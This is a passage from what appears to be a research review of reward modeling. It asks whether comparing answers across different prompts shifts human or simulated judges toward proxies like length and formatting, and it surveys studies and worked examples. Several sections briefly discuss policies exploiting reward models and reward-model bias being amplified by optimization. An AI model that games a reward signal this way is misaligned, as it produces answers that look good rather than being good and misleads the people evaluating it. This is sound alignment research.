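In a further test, JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark. The benchmark adjusts its results for length, so length is a less likely explanation for that gain. But Bansal and colleagues collected no new cross-prompt judgments for this run, so we can't tell from it what happens when judges fall back on length. They took about 60,000 existing same-prompt comparisons, paired the winning answer to one prompt with the losing answer to another, and assumed the winner was better.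 In their own data, judges preferred such a winner only 52 percent of the time.

### How unlike the answers were

Both answers in each cross-prompt pair came from the same dataset. Two summaries of different Reddit posts are highly comparable, since a judge can check both for accuracy and completeness. The answers about the dog and the chili recipe are less alike, but both are short replies to everyday questions. No judge compared answers as different as a corrected program and a letter of condolence. The summary results therefore cover cross-prompt comparison within one task, and the question results only partly cover cross-task comparison.

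Bansal and colleagues warn that people may struggle to compare answers when the instructions are very dissimilar. Their example pairs an answer about how to cook fried rice with one about how to steal a neighbor's wifi. Because the first instruction asks for help and the second seeks something harmful, they expect annotators to be biased towards one kind of answer. They suggest measuring how similar two instructions are before deciding whether to pair them.

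This warning supports the idea that the pairing can change which criterion decides, but it is an expectation, not a result. Filtering by similarity would also remove the cross-task pairs that matter most to the hypothesis. Because Bansal and colleagues released their data, others could at least check whether longer answers win more often in cross-prompt comparisons than in same-prompt ones. Researchers can test the idea more directly with simulated annotators, whose criteria they choose in advance, but such tests can't show which criteria people use.

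### Language models choosing between unlike outcomes

GPT-3.5 did most of the labeling in this study, so how language models compare unlike things also matters. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on a set of 500 outcomes as different as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair tested, a model had to state which outcome it would prefer. The researchers asked in both orders and combined the answers.

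They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome an average utility and a spread, and calculates the chance that one outcome beats another from the gap between their averages relative to their spreads. The fit was better for larger tested models, and in the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. This coherence doesn't show what criterion a model used to choose, since a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would be just as coherent.

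Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices varied systematically with the content of the outcomes. They asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to each country's utilities. From these curves, they could calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility for a model as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. These exchange rates don't explain why the model ranked some outcomes above others.

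Surface features can produce consistent choices. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, with no right answer. They used 50 wordings of the question and swapped the order of each pair. The larger number won 70 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the model. In four of the five models, names that began with a vowel won about three quarters of their comparisons with names that didn't.

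Models don't always prefer longer options. Length had no clear effect on their choices between baby names, and they tended to avoid longer city names. Small changes in the wording could also strengthen or weaken a feature's influence. However, these options were short and similar, and Blumer and colleagues chose them partly because longer texts are harder to analyze.

Other researchers doubt that a single set of utilities describes a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Across seven models and four tasks, from comparing city populations to judging jokes, the choices in nearly every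 case broke this rule more than noise could explain.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, however, one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks, and only jokes required more, at about three rankings.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) appears to point the other way. Across seven recent models, a single ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Both results can hold, because a ranking may predict which option usually wins without predicting how often it wins. The study also fitted separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies, so the high accuracy applies within categories. It also found a gap between the preferences it measured and the models' behavior.

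The task a model is doing also affects how it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make such choices while writing texts such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories varied considerably. Exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life into about four or about 25.

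Forcing a choice can also make preferences look firmer than they are. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked about preferences directly, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. A training set built from forced choices would record a winner in all of these cases.

To find out which criteria a model uses, researchers have to estimate how much each attribute contributes to its choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this with a standard economic model of choice, which converts the weight of each attribute into how much money the language model would give up for it. The estimates changed with what the prompt revealed about the user, and describing a feature in positive terms also had a strong effect. The same approach could measure how much length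 matters when a judge compares a program with a letter, since both have a length. Measuring their quality on a common scale would be harder, but without that measurement, a preference for longer answers could simply mean that the longer answers were better.

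## Training reward models on simulated comparisons across prompts

Bansal and colleagues trained an AI system directly on judgments, without a separate reward model. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on cross-prompt comparisons and got better results than with same-prompt ones. Sun and colleagues' work is the strongest case for using cross-prompt comparisons, but they simulated the judges, and each judge applied one standard to every pair.

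### Why answers to different prompts are easier to tell apart

Reward models have to learn from very few comparisons per answer. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of chatbots, in which people had compared 130 AI models more than 1.7 million times, so each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. An answer in a reward model's training data usually appears in just one. A single result can't establish the answer's score, so the reward model has to learn how scores depend on the features of answers. It can learn this from any pair, even if the answers respond to different prompts.

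Judges are more likely to pick the better answer when it is much better. Sun and colleagues describe this with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × gap))

The gap is the size of the difference between the two answers' true scores, and k is the judge's skill. A judge with a skill of 0 is guessing, while one with a skill of 1 is right 62 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88 percent when it is 2.

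Two answers that one AI system gives to the same prompt are often about equally good. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because the system handles some prompts better than others. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, judges label cross-prompt pairs correctly at least as often as same-prompt pairs, averaged over prompts. They assume that the quality scores of answers to each prompt follow a symmetrical distribution with a single peak, and that its shape is the same for every prompt, though its center and spread can vary. They also assume that a judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and rises with that gap at a diminishing rate.

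One of the proof's two steps concerns prompts whose answers differ in average quality. Differences between two answers to the same prompt cluster around zero. If one prompt's answers are on average 2 points better than another's, the differences between the two prompts' answers cluster around 2, so large gaps are more common.

Comparing answers across prompts also widens the typical gap in scores when answers vary more for one prompt than for another, even if both prompts have the same average score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 3 for another. The difference between two answers to the same prompt then has a standard deviation of 1.41 for the first prompt and 4.24 for the second, which averages 2.83. The difference between an answer to the first prompt and an answer to the second has a standard deviation of 3.16.

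Sun and colleagues state the theorem for a broad family of distributions, but one step of the proof assumes that the difference between two scores has the same shape of distribution as a single score, only √2 times as wide. This is true of normal distributions but not in general, so the proof as written covers only the normal case.

Sun and colleagues calculate that a judge with a skill of 1 labels 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and 72.5 percent when the variance is 2. These figures are for same-prompt pairs, but the formula extends to cross-prompt pairs if the prompts' averages are also normally distributed. If the scores within each prompt have a variance of 1 and the averages do too, scores across all prompts have a variance of 2, and accuracy rises from 67.5 percent for same-prompt pairs to 72.5 percent for cross-prompt pairs.

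Both percentages are probably too low. The difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score. The derivation in the paper's appendix includes this doubling, but the printed figures seem to omit it. Including it gives an accuracy of 72.5 percent for same-prompt pairs and 77.8 percent for cross-prompt pairs. The benefit of cross-prompt pairs is about 5 percentage points with or without the doubling.

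Real prompts may differ less than in this example, where half the variation lies between prompts. In HelpSteer, an earlier edition of NVIDIA's dataset, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 26 percent of the variation in human ratings. With that share, the corrected accuracy would rise only from 72.5 to about 75 percent. In the next edition, HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation lay between prompts, so the benefit would nearly vanish. These ratings are an imperfect guide, though, because people who rate answers one at a time may judge each against others of its kind.

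### Results with simulated judges

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on six AI models. Three were open models with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were the same models after further training on answers from GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each. Each model wrote ten answers to every training prompt.

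Sun and colleagues scored the answers with an existing reward model and treated its scores as the truth. To simulate a judgment, they used the formula above to turn the gap between two scores into a probability of a correct label, then drew the label at random using that probability. In the main comparison, the simulated judge had a skill of 1. Other runs used skills from 0.5 to 10, which produced error rates of 5 to 38 percent, a range they consider realistic for people.

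Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on 40,000 labels, either from same-prompt pairs or from pairs drawn at random across prompts. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 answers to each of about 2,300 new prompts, then scoring the chosen answers with the original reward model. Cross-prompt labels led to substantially better answers overall, across both datasets, the six systems and three kinds of reward model. They found the same on two further datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

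Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of this work, attribute the benefit of cross-prompt comparisons to same-prompt answers being too alike. When they paired the two middle-ranked of the ten answers to each prompt, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, cross-prompt labels helped less but did no evident harm.

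Developers can't pick out the middle two answers, or the best and worst, unless they already have a reward model, so in practice they would pair random answers. If scores are normally distributed, the middle two of ten answers are on average 0.25 standard deviations apart, two random answers 1.13, and the best and worst 3.08. But in the experiments, the gap between random answers was close to the gap between the middle two. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary same-prompt pairs are probably often too similar to teach a reward model much.

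### An accurate label can still teach little

The theorem is about how often labels are right, not how useful they are. Suppose all answers to the program prompt score about 100 points higher than answers to the letter prompt. Judges would label every cross-prompt pair correctly, but a reward model couldn't learn from those labels which of two programs is better. The experiments are more convincing than the theorem because best-of-500 sampling tests how well a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt.

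Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied which pairs are worth labeling. Their method is a form of active learning, in which a model trains on some labels, helps select the next pairs for judges to label, and trains again. They measure a pair's value by its Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. If a score depends on a single feature, the formula is

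information = d² × p × (1 − p)

where d is the difference between the answers on that feature and p is the probability that the first one wins. A large difference helps because the feature has more chance to show its effect. But a predictable result teaches little, just as a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

If the feature has a weight of 1, the information is 0.20 when the answers differ by 1 point, peaks at 0.44 when they differ by 2.4 points, and falls to 0.17 when they differ by 5. Wider gaps between prompts therefore help only until the difference reaches about 2.4 points. With many features, the best pairs differ in many ways but have similar overall scores, and such pairs are easier to find across prompts.

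Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three AI systems and the same two Anthropic datasets. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 same-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt pairs, or 25 million if each pair is counted in both orders, as their total seems to do. They used each method to choose from a random 20,000 of the available pairs. The labels again came from reward models.

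Methods based on Fisher information worked best with both same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases. The method that gained most picks pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict with the current model. This may be because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often nearly identical, while answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many ways.

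For a simulated judge, comparing a program with a letter is no harder than comparing any other pair with the same gap in quality. But if the two were about equally good, a person would have little reason to prefer either on quality and almost no common features to compare, so even a slight preference for longer or smoother text could decide the choice. Active learning could therefore send human judges the pairs for which shallow proxies for quality matter most.

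### Judges with one rule for every pair

These experiments all used a reward model as the annotator, so they don't show what human judges would do. The annotating model scored each answer from its text and prompt alone, and the simulation then compared the two scores. An answer's score therefore could not depend on the other answer. If an extra 100 words added half a point to a letter's score when it was compared with another letter, they added the same half point when it was compared with a program. Sun and colleagues' design thus excluded criterion shift, so their results can't count as evidence that it is rare or harmless.

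The simulation may also have exaggerated the differences between prompts. If the annotating models had large prompt constants, like the models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, some of the wide gaps in the simulation came from those constants rather than from differences in quality. The labels still counted as correct because the simulation used the annotating model's scores as the truth.

The theorem also requires judges to be equally skilled with both kinds of pair. In the example where prompt averages double the variance, the benefit disappears if a judge's skill is 29 percent lower for cross-prompt pairs, because the lower skill offsets the wider gaps. Skill could easily drop that much when a judge has to read two prompts and understand two tasks.

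The limited evidence from people suggests that they are less skilled at comparing responses across prompts. If they were equally skilled with both kinds of pair and the gaps were at least as wide across prompts, two annotators should agree on cross-prompt pairs at least as often as on same-prompt pairs. In the joint preference study, they agreed less often. The lower agreement could be simple noise, however, and doesn't establish that annotators changed their criteria.

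In an appendix, Shen and colleagues conclude that cross-prompt labeling is possible in practice if every answer has a single numerical value, given its prompt, and people choose according to that value. The easiest case is two prompts that differ by one word but mean the same thing, since the same answers will be helpful or harmful for both. They also consider that values might change so abruptly between prompts that what a reward model learns from one doesn't apply to another. They are more hopeful if prompts vary along relatively few dimensions and values change smoothly along them, because cross-prompt labels could then help the reward model learn how value depends on the prompt.

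These are two separate conditions, one about judges and one about prompts. Smooth changes in value would help a reward model generalize from a request for a condolence letter to a request for an apology, but a judge could still use different criteria for a letter and a program. Ruling that out would require people to choose by a single value. Walasek and Brown doubt that they do, and the cycles in Kivetz and Simonson's experiments show that people don't always do so even when choosing between computers.

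### Giving more weight to similar prompts

One response is to rely mainly on pairs with similar prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RPO, which extends DPO to cross-prompt pairs. Suppose one user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks why sunlight matters for plant growth. DPO contrasts the better and worse answers to each question separately, while RPO also contrasts the better answer about photosynthesis with the worse answer about sunlight.

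If a batch contains eight prompts, each with a winning and a losing answer, RPO can form 64 pairs of a winner and a loser. Eight of these are same-prompt pairs and 56 are cross-prompt pairs. RPO multiplies the difference between the two scores in each pair by a weight that depends on how similar the prompts are:

weight = exp(−distance / τ)

A separate language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance measures how much the two lists differ in direction. The distance is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The constant τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the best-performing version, τ is 0.5, so a pair with unrelated prompts gets 0.14 times the weight of a same-prompt pair.

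The method then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each winner. If all eight prompts are unrelated, the same-prompt pair ends up with 51 percent of the weight and each of the seven cross-prompt pairs with 7 percent. So when a batch contains no similar prompts, the unrelated ones can still have considerable combined influence.

Yin and colleagues tested several weightings on Mistral-7B, using the Anthropic data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

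| Pairs used in training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Same-prompt pairs only (DPO) | 72.3% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 68.4% |
| All pairs, 80 percent of the weight on the same prompt | 69.9% |
| Winners and losers shuffled separately, weighted by similarity | 75.0% |
| All pairs, weighted by similarity | 78.5% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only answers to related prompts make useful pairs, but the evidence that unrelated prompts do harm is thin. The test seems to have used 256 comparisons, since all five percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 256. If so, equal weighting won only ten fewer comparisons than DPO, which could be chance. The advantage of similarity weighting is better supported, since it also beat DPO by 5.1 and 9.4 points on two LLaMA models. But it needed large enough batches. With two prompts per processor instead of eight, similarity weighting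 won 71.5 percent of comparisons on Mistral-7B, slightly fewer than DPO.

RPO treats an answer that won on one prompt as better than an answer that lost on another, without anyone comparing the two. So if unrelated prompts do harm training, criterion shift can't be the reason. The joint preference study found that judges who compared such answers directly preferred the earlier winner only about half the time, with many ties. Many of RPO's assumed labels are therefore probably wrong, and pairing answers from similar prompts may reduce the errors.

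Another possible reason is the prompt constant, a term in DPO's full formula for an answer's score. Yin and colleagues leave it out, even for cross-prompt pairs, because it is hard to estimate. They argue that the constant should be nearly equal for similar prompts, and that the low weight on pairs from dissimilar prompts limits the error.

If developers weighted real cross-prompt judgments by similarity, a comparison of condolence letters written for two different requests would count for a lot, while a comparison of a program with a letter would count for very little. This would reduce the influence of the pairs most likely to change a judge's criteria, but it would also lose most of the information that puts different tasks on a common scale.

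### Noise, prompt constants and criterion shifts

An unlike pair can affect a judge's choices in three ways. It can add noise, meaning the judge uses the usual criteria but makes more mistakes. It can add a prompt constant, as when a judge favors any answer to a medical question over any joke. Or it can cause a criterion shift, meaning the judge uses different criteria. With enough data and a reward model that can tell the prompts apart, only a criterion shift changes the ideal ranking of answers to the same prompt.

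The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose judges care about an answer's quality (how well it does its task) and its polish (how smooth and tidy it looks). In same-prompt comparisons, they give quality a weight of 1.0 and polish 0.2. Answers A and B are corrections of the same program. A has a quality of 2 and a polish of 0, and B has a quality of 1 and a polish of 2. A therefore scores 2.0, and B scores 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4.

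The table shows how a reward model would score the same two answers if it had learned from judges affected in each way. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores.

| What the judgments reflect | Weight of quality | Weight of polish | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt criteria | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 65% |
| More noise | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 56% |
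| A prompt constant of 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 65% |
| A criterion shift | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 23% |

Noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, because each feature predicts the judges' choices less well. Quality still counts five times as much as polish, so A still scores higher. Developers would have to pay for about six times as many labels to be equally confident that A is better, but collecting more labels does solve the problem.

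The prompt constant doesn't change which answer wins among answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came close to testing this. They trained reward models to match each prompt's average rating, but for some models they shuffled the averages between prompts, which is like teaching a reward model the wrong prompt constants. When the larger models selected answers from a pool covering all prompts, those trained on shuffled averages chose answers that people had rated 0.078 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, than the answers chosen by those trained on the correct averages. When the models picked the best of four answers to each prompt, the difference was 0.021 points and could have been due to chance.

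Prompt constants do matter a great deal for selecting answers from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that if six published reward models had kept their rankings within each prompt but selected the ideal number of answers from each, the average rating of the selected answers could have risen by up to 0.36 to 0.48 points, depending on the model. Perfect rankings within prompts would then have added at most another 0.035 to 0.055 points. Reliable cross-prompt judgments could therefore be more valuable for filtering training data than for teaching an AI system to write better answers.

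A reward model can also mistake a prompt constant for the effect of some feature of the answers. Suppose judges prefer programs to letters only because they consider programming requests more important. Programs are usually longer, so the reward model may learn to reward length. Its input includes both prompts, so it could learn to attribute the wins to the task instead, but the cross-task labels alone may not settle which explanation is right. Same-prompt comparisons would help because both answers are for the same task, so the task's importance can't explain why the longer one wins.

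A criterion shift does more lasting damage. In the example, cross-task judges give quality a weight of 0.4 and polish a weight of 0.8, perhaps because polish is easier than quality to compare between a program and a letter. A reward model trained only on their choices scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0, so it ranks the worse program higher. Training on more labels of the same kind would only fit the wrong weights more precisely.

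*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. Criterion shift is one way the approximation can fail, because the model gives each answer a single score regardless of the answer it is compared with. It can't represent that polish counts for more when people compare a program with a letter than when they compare two programs. If the training data include both kinds of judgment about similar answers, the reward model's scores have to be a compromise between them.

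The simplest assumption is that the compromise is an average of the two sets of weights, in proportion to the number of labels. If a share f of the labels is cross-task, the scores are:

A = 2.0 − 1.2f

B = 1.4 + 0.6f

When a quarter of the labels come from cross-task pairs, the reward model still scores A above B, 1.7 to 1.55. The scores are equal at 1.6 when the share is a third, and B scores higher when the share is larger. If cross-task pairs added only noise, A would score higher at any share.

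Averaging by the number of labels is a rough assumption that the experiments above don't test. Cross-task labels might count for more, because Fisher information depends on the square of the difference between the answers. If the answers in cross-task pairs differ twice as much in both quality and polish, each label could have up to four times the influence. A would then lose its lead once a ninth of the labels were cross-task, not a third. The more predictable the outcomes of these pairs, the higher that share would be. The wide gaps that make cross-prompt labels so useful with a consistent judge would also increase the influence of a judge whose criteria had shifted.

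The average could also overstate the damage. If developers collected same-prompt labels for programs and used cross-task labels only to compare letters with recipes, a flexible reward model could learn separate weights for programs and still rank them well. The example also assumes a large shift, with polish rising from a fifth of quality's weight to twice quality's weight. If cross-task judges gave quality a weight of 0.8 and polish 0.3, A would score 1.6 and B 1.4, so the reward model would still prefer A even if it had learned only from cross-task comparisons.

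## Length, fluency and formatting in reward models trained the usual way

Reward models tend to score long, neatly formatted answers highly even when trained only on same-prompt comparisons, so cross-task comparisons can't be the cause. The hypothesis has to be that cross-task comparisons make this tendency stronger. To test that, we need to know how strong the tendency is without them.

Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that longer answers tended to win in datasets of human preferences. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) that assertive wording influences human judges. But a correlation with length is hard to interpret, because longer answers may also be more complete. More recent studies therefore change one feature of an answer and try to keep the rest the same.

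### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the results to remove the exaggeration. They compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a large public collection of comparisons, scored the same answers, and three general-purpose AI models also judged them.

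The models scored the answer with a list higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer answer higher in 60.1 percent, where about 50 percent would indicate no preference. The length figure is less certain than it looks, because a hundred pairs is a small sample and the rewrites changed more than length. For example, one answer about the benefits of exercise grew from 10 words to 41, but it also gained a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol.

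People chose the lists about as often as the reward models did, so a high score for a list mostly reflects what people choose. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, and on 39.4 percent of pairs across all five features.

Some of this disagreement would occur without any bias. Two judges who each independently pick the exaggerated answer 60 percent of the time disagree on 48 percent of pairs. A better measure of bias is the gap between how often reward models pick the exaggerated answer and how often people do, and that gap averaged 20.5 percentage points.

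Fluency is harder to isolate. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues came close in *SEAL* (2025) by measuring eloquence. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features of the texts in 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score. The regression included a constant for each prompt, so differences between prompts could not distort the estimates.

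Eloquence added 0.81 points to an answer's score and harmlessness added 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on same-prompt comparisons, added 1.40 points for eloquence. Training on those comparisons therefore seems to have reduced the reward for fluency in this case, perhaps because it taught the model to reward harmlessness. The reward model was small and is now old. Eloquent answers may also have been better in ways the 19 features missed.

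### How a proxy gets into the score

Judges may favor the proxy because they like it or because their guidelines tell them to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators compared answers for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. The guidelines put following instructions first and correctness second, but also told annotators to prefer better formatting. They discouraged unnecessary length and told annotators to choose the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied.

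The annotators also wrote down their reasons. A language model found that 77.5 percent of these explanations discussed helpfulness, 61.4 percent correctness and 23.6 percent length or brevity. As with Johnson's students, these figures don't measure how much each quality affected the choices.

A reward model can also learn a proxy that no judge cares about, if the proxy correlates with something judges do care about. Suppose judges always choose the more complete answer, and that answer is also the longer one in 70 percent of pairs. A reward model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would correctly predict 70 percent of their choices. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5 percent of the time, while the figure for jargon was only 54.4 percent.

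On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices averaged 0.36. The correlation with people's choices was −0.12, so people slightly disliked these features overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. But the imbalance for jargon was so small that it may not fully explain the reward models' preference for it, and the underlying language models may already have associated jargon with quality.

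Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They exaggerated a feature in answers that had already lost, paired each altered answer with the original winner and continued training on these pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent because the training overcorrected. Developers can use this method only against proxies they already suspect.

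Optimization can enlarge a small bias in the score. Suppose quality and length vary independently and follow normal distributions, and a reward model gives length 0.3 times the weight of quality. If developers keep the highest-scoring of four answers, it will on average be 0.3 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and this rises to 0.87 if they choose from 500.

Wang and colleagues saw answers grow longer with one optimization method and shorter with another. They started with a Llama model whose answers on a test set averaged 1,729 characters. DPO, which learns directly from the recorded choices, shortened the average to about 1,500. REINFORCE, in which the system writes new answers and a reward model scores them, raised it to 2,200.

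The annotators therefore don't seem to have preferred longer answers, but the reward model apparently gave higher scores to length or something that came with it. The extra text may have been useful, since the system's score on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, rose from 38.1 to 57.6 percent.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents a way to detect excessive optimization. Its reward model compresses each answer into an internal description meant to keep only what predicts people's preferences. The descriptions of answers that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from those of ordinary answers. But the compression keeps whatever predicts the choices in the training data, so if cross-task judges chose by length, it would keep length too.

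### Judges who miss what is costly to check

Judges can see length and formatting at a glance, but checking a fact or running a program takes effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this difference into a model of choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks answer A over answer B is the difference between their scores. In Xing's model, it is

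log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better A would seem to a judge who had considered everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that can vary from pair to pair. The default is a tendency, independent of checking, to pick one answer, for instance because it comes first or looks tidier.

Suppose a short answer is 1 point better than a long one, but the long one has a default advantage of 0.3. If attention is 1, the log odds for the short answer are 0.7, and judges choose it 67 percent of the time. If attention falls to 0.2, the log odds are −0.1, and judges choose it only 47.5 percent of the time. Length now outweighs the quality difference that judges notice, even though their preference for length hasn't changed.

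Cross-task comparisons could easily reduce the judge's attention, because they give the judge more to take in. In Xing's model, inattention shrinks only the weight of quality, whereas the noise in the earlier example shrank the weights of quality and polish equally. Inattention therefore has the same effect as a criterion shift, and length could gain relative weight even if comparing unlike answers didn't draw attention to it.

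Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Two answers about a medicine might read equally well, although one omits a dangerous interaction. If judges don't check for interactions, they may split evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model will treat the answers as equally good. The number of labels needed to find the better answer is proportional to the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

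Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. Judges easily see why B is better than C, but mostly miss why A is better than B or C.

| Comparison | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 52% |
| A against C | 53% |
| B against C | 62% |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 105 times and B wins 110. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first, and collecting more of the same labels would not correct this ranking.

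Xing also proves that developers generally can't separate value, attention and default using choices alone. For example, if judges split evenly between a program and a letter, developers can't tell from the votes alone whether the two are equally good or the judges missed something.

To test the theory, Xing analyzed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. The votes contained more cyclic preferences than chance would explain, so no single score per model could fit them. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could other causes, such as judges following whichever attribute two options share. In a separate dataset of visual judgments, people's sensitivity to real differences varied about sixfold, and response times indicated how large a difference was. Developers could record judges' response times to get the same information.

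### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

A judge or reward model that relies on length can choose between two answers without reading the prompt. An answer usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model rarely has to learn that the same answer would be a poor response to a different prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a published reward model by replacing the prompts with random ones. The gaps between the scores of winning and losing answers stayed centered on their original values.

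Mao and colleagues therefore split the gap between two answers' scores into two parts. The prompt-free part depends only on the answers, and the prompt-related part is what remains after subtracting it. They compute the prompt-free gap, here called c, by scoring the same two answers under many prompts and finding the value for which

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − c))) = 0.5

Subtracting c from the reward gap between two answers under each prompt makes the average probability of favoring the first answer 0.5. Suppose the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 2, 1 and 0. Then c is 1, because the remaining gaps of 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27, which average 0.5. Under the first prompt, half of the 2-point gap is prompt-free and half is prompt-related.

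A single extreme prompt could dominate the simpler alternative, a plain average of the gaps. If the gap is 10 under one prompt and −1 under four others, the plain average is 1.2, which favors the first answer even though the second wins under four of the five prompts. The formula gives −0.49, which favors the second. In practice, prompts more likely to produce the two answers get more weight. The average in the formula falls steadily as c rises, so a computer can find c by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

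To see whether the prompt-free part picks up a known proxy, Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the longer answer won 80 percent of the comparisons. A small reward model trained on this set quickly learned to favor length, and its prompt-free gap rose for pairs the longer answer had won and fell for pairs the shorter one had won. The model averaged 50.6 percent, close to chance, on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers.

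They then trained mainly on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and postponed the others, which raised the average to 55.8 percent. With an ordinary training set, the same change raised accuracy from 63 to 72 percent for a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A large prompt-free part is a useful but imperfect warning sign. It can come from a generic criterion such as length, which applies whatever the prompt is, but some generic criteria are good. False statements about history and incoherent sentences are usually faults under any prompt. Answers also reveal a lot about their prompts, so a reward model could recognize a condolence letter and judge its tact without seeing the request.

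The prompt-free part can also miss proxies. If a reward model favored length only in answers to programming requests, part of that bias would count as prompt-related. Mao and colleagues note that on ordinary datasets, the prompt-free part may not correspond to any particular feature.

Another test is whether reward models can change their ranking when users want something different. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, with styles that differed in conciseness, formality and three other respects. They then wrote prompts that made each answer the best choice in turn. For instance, a user might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, or for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

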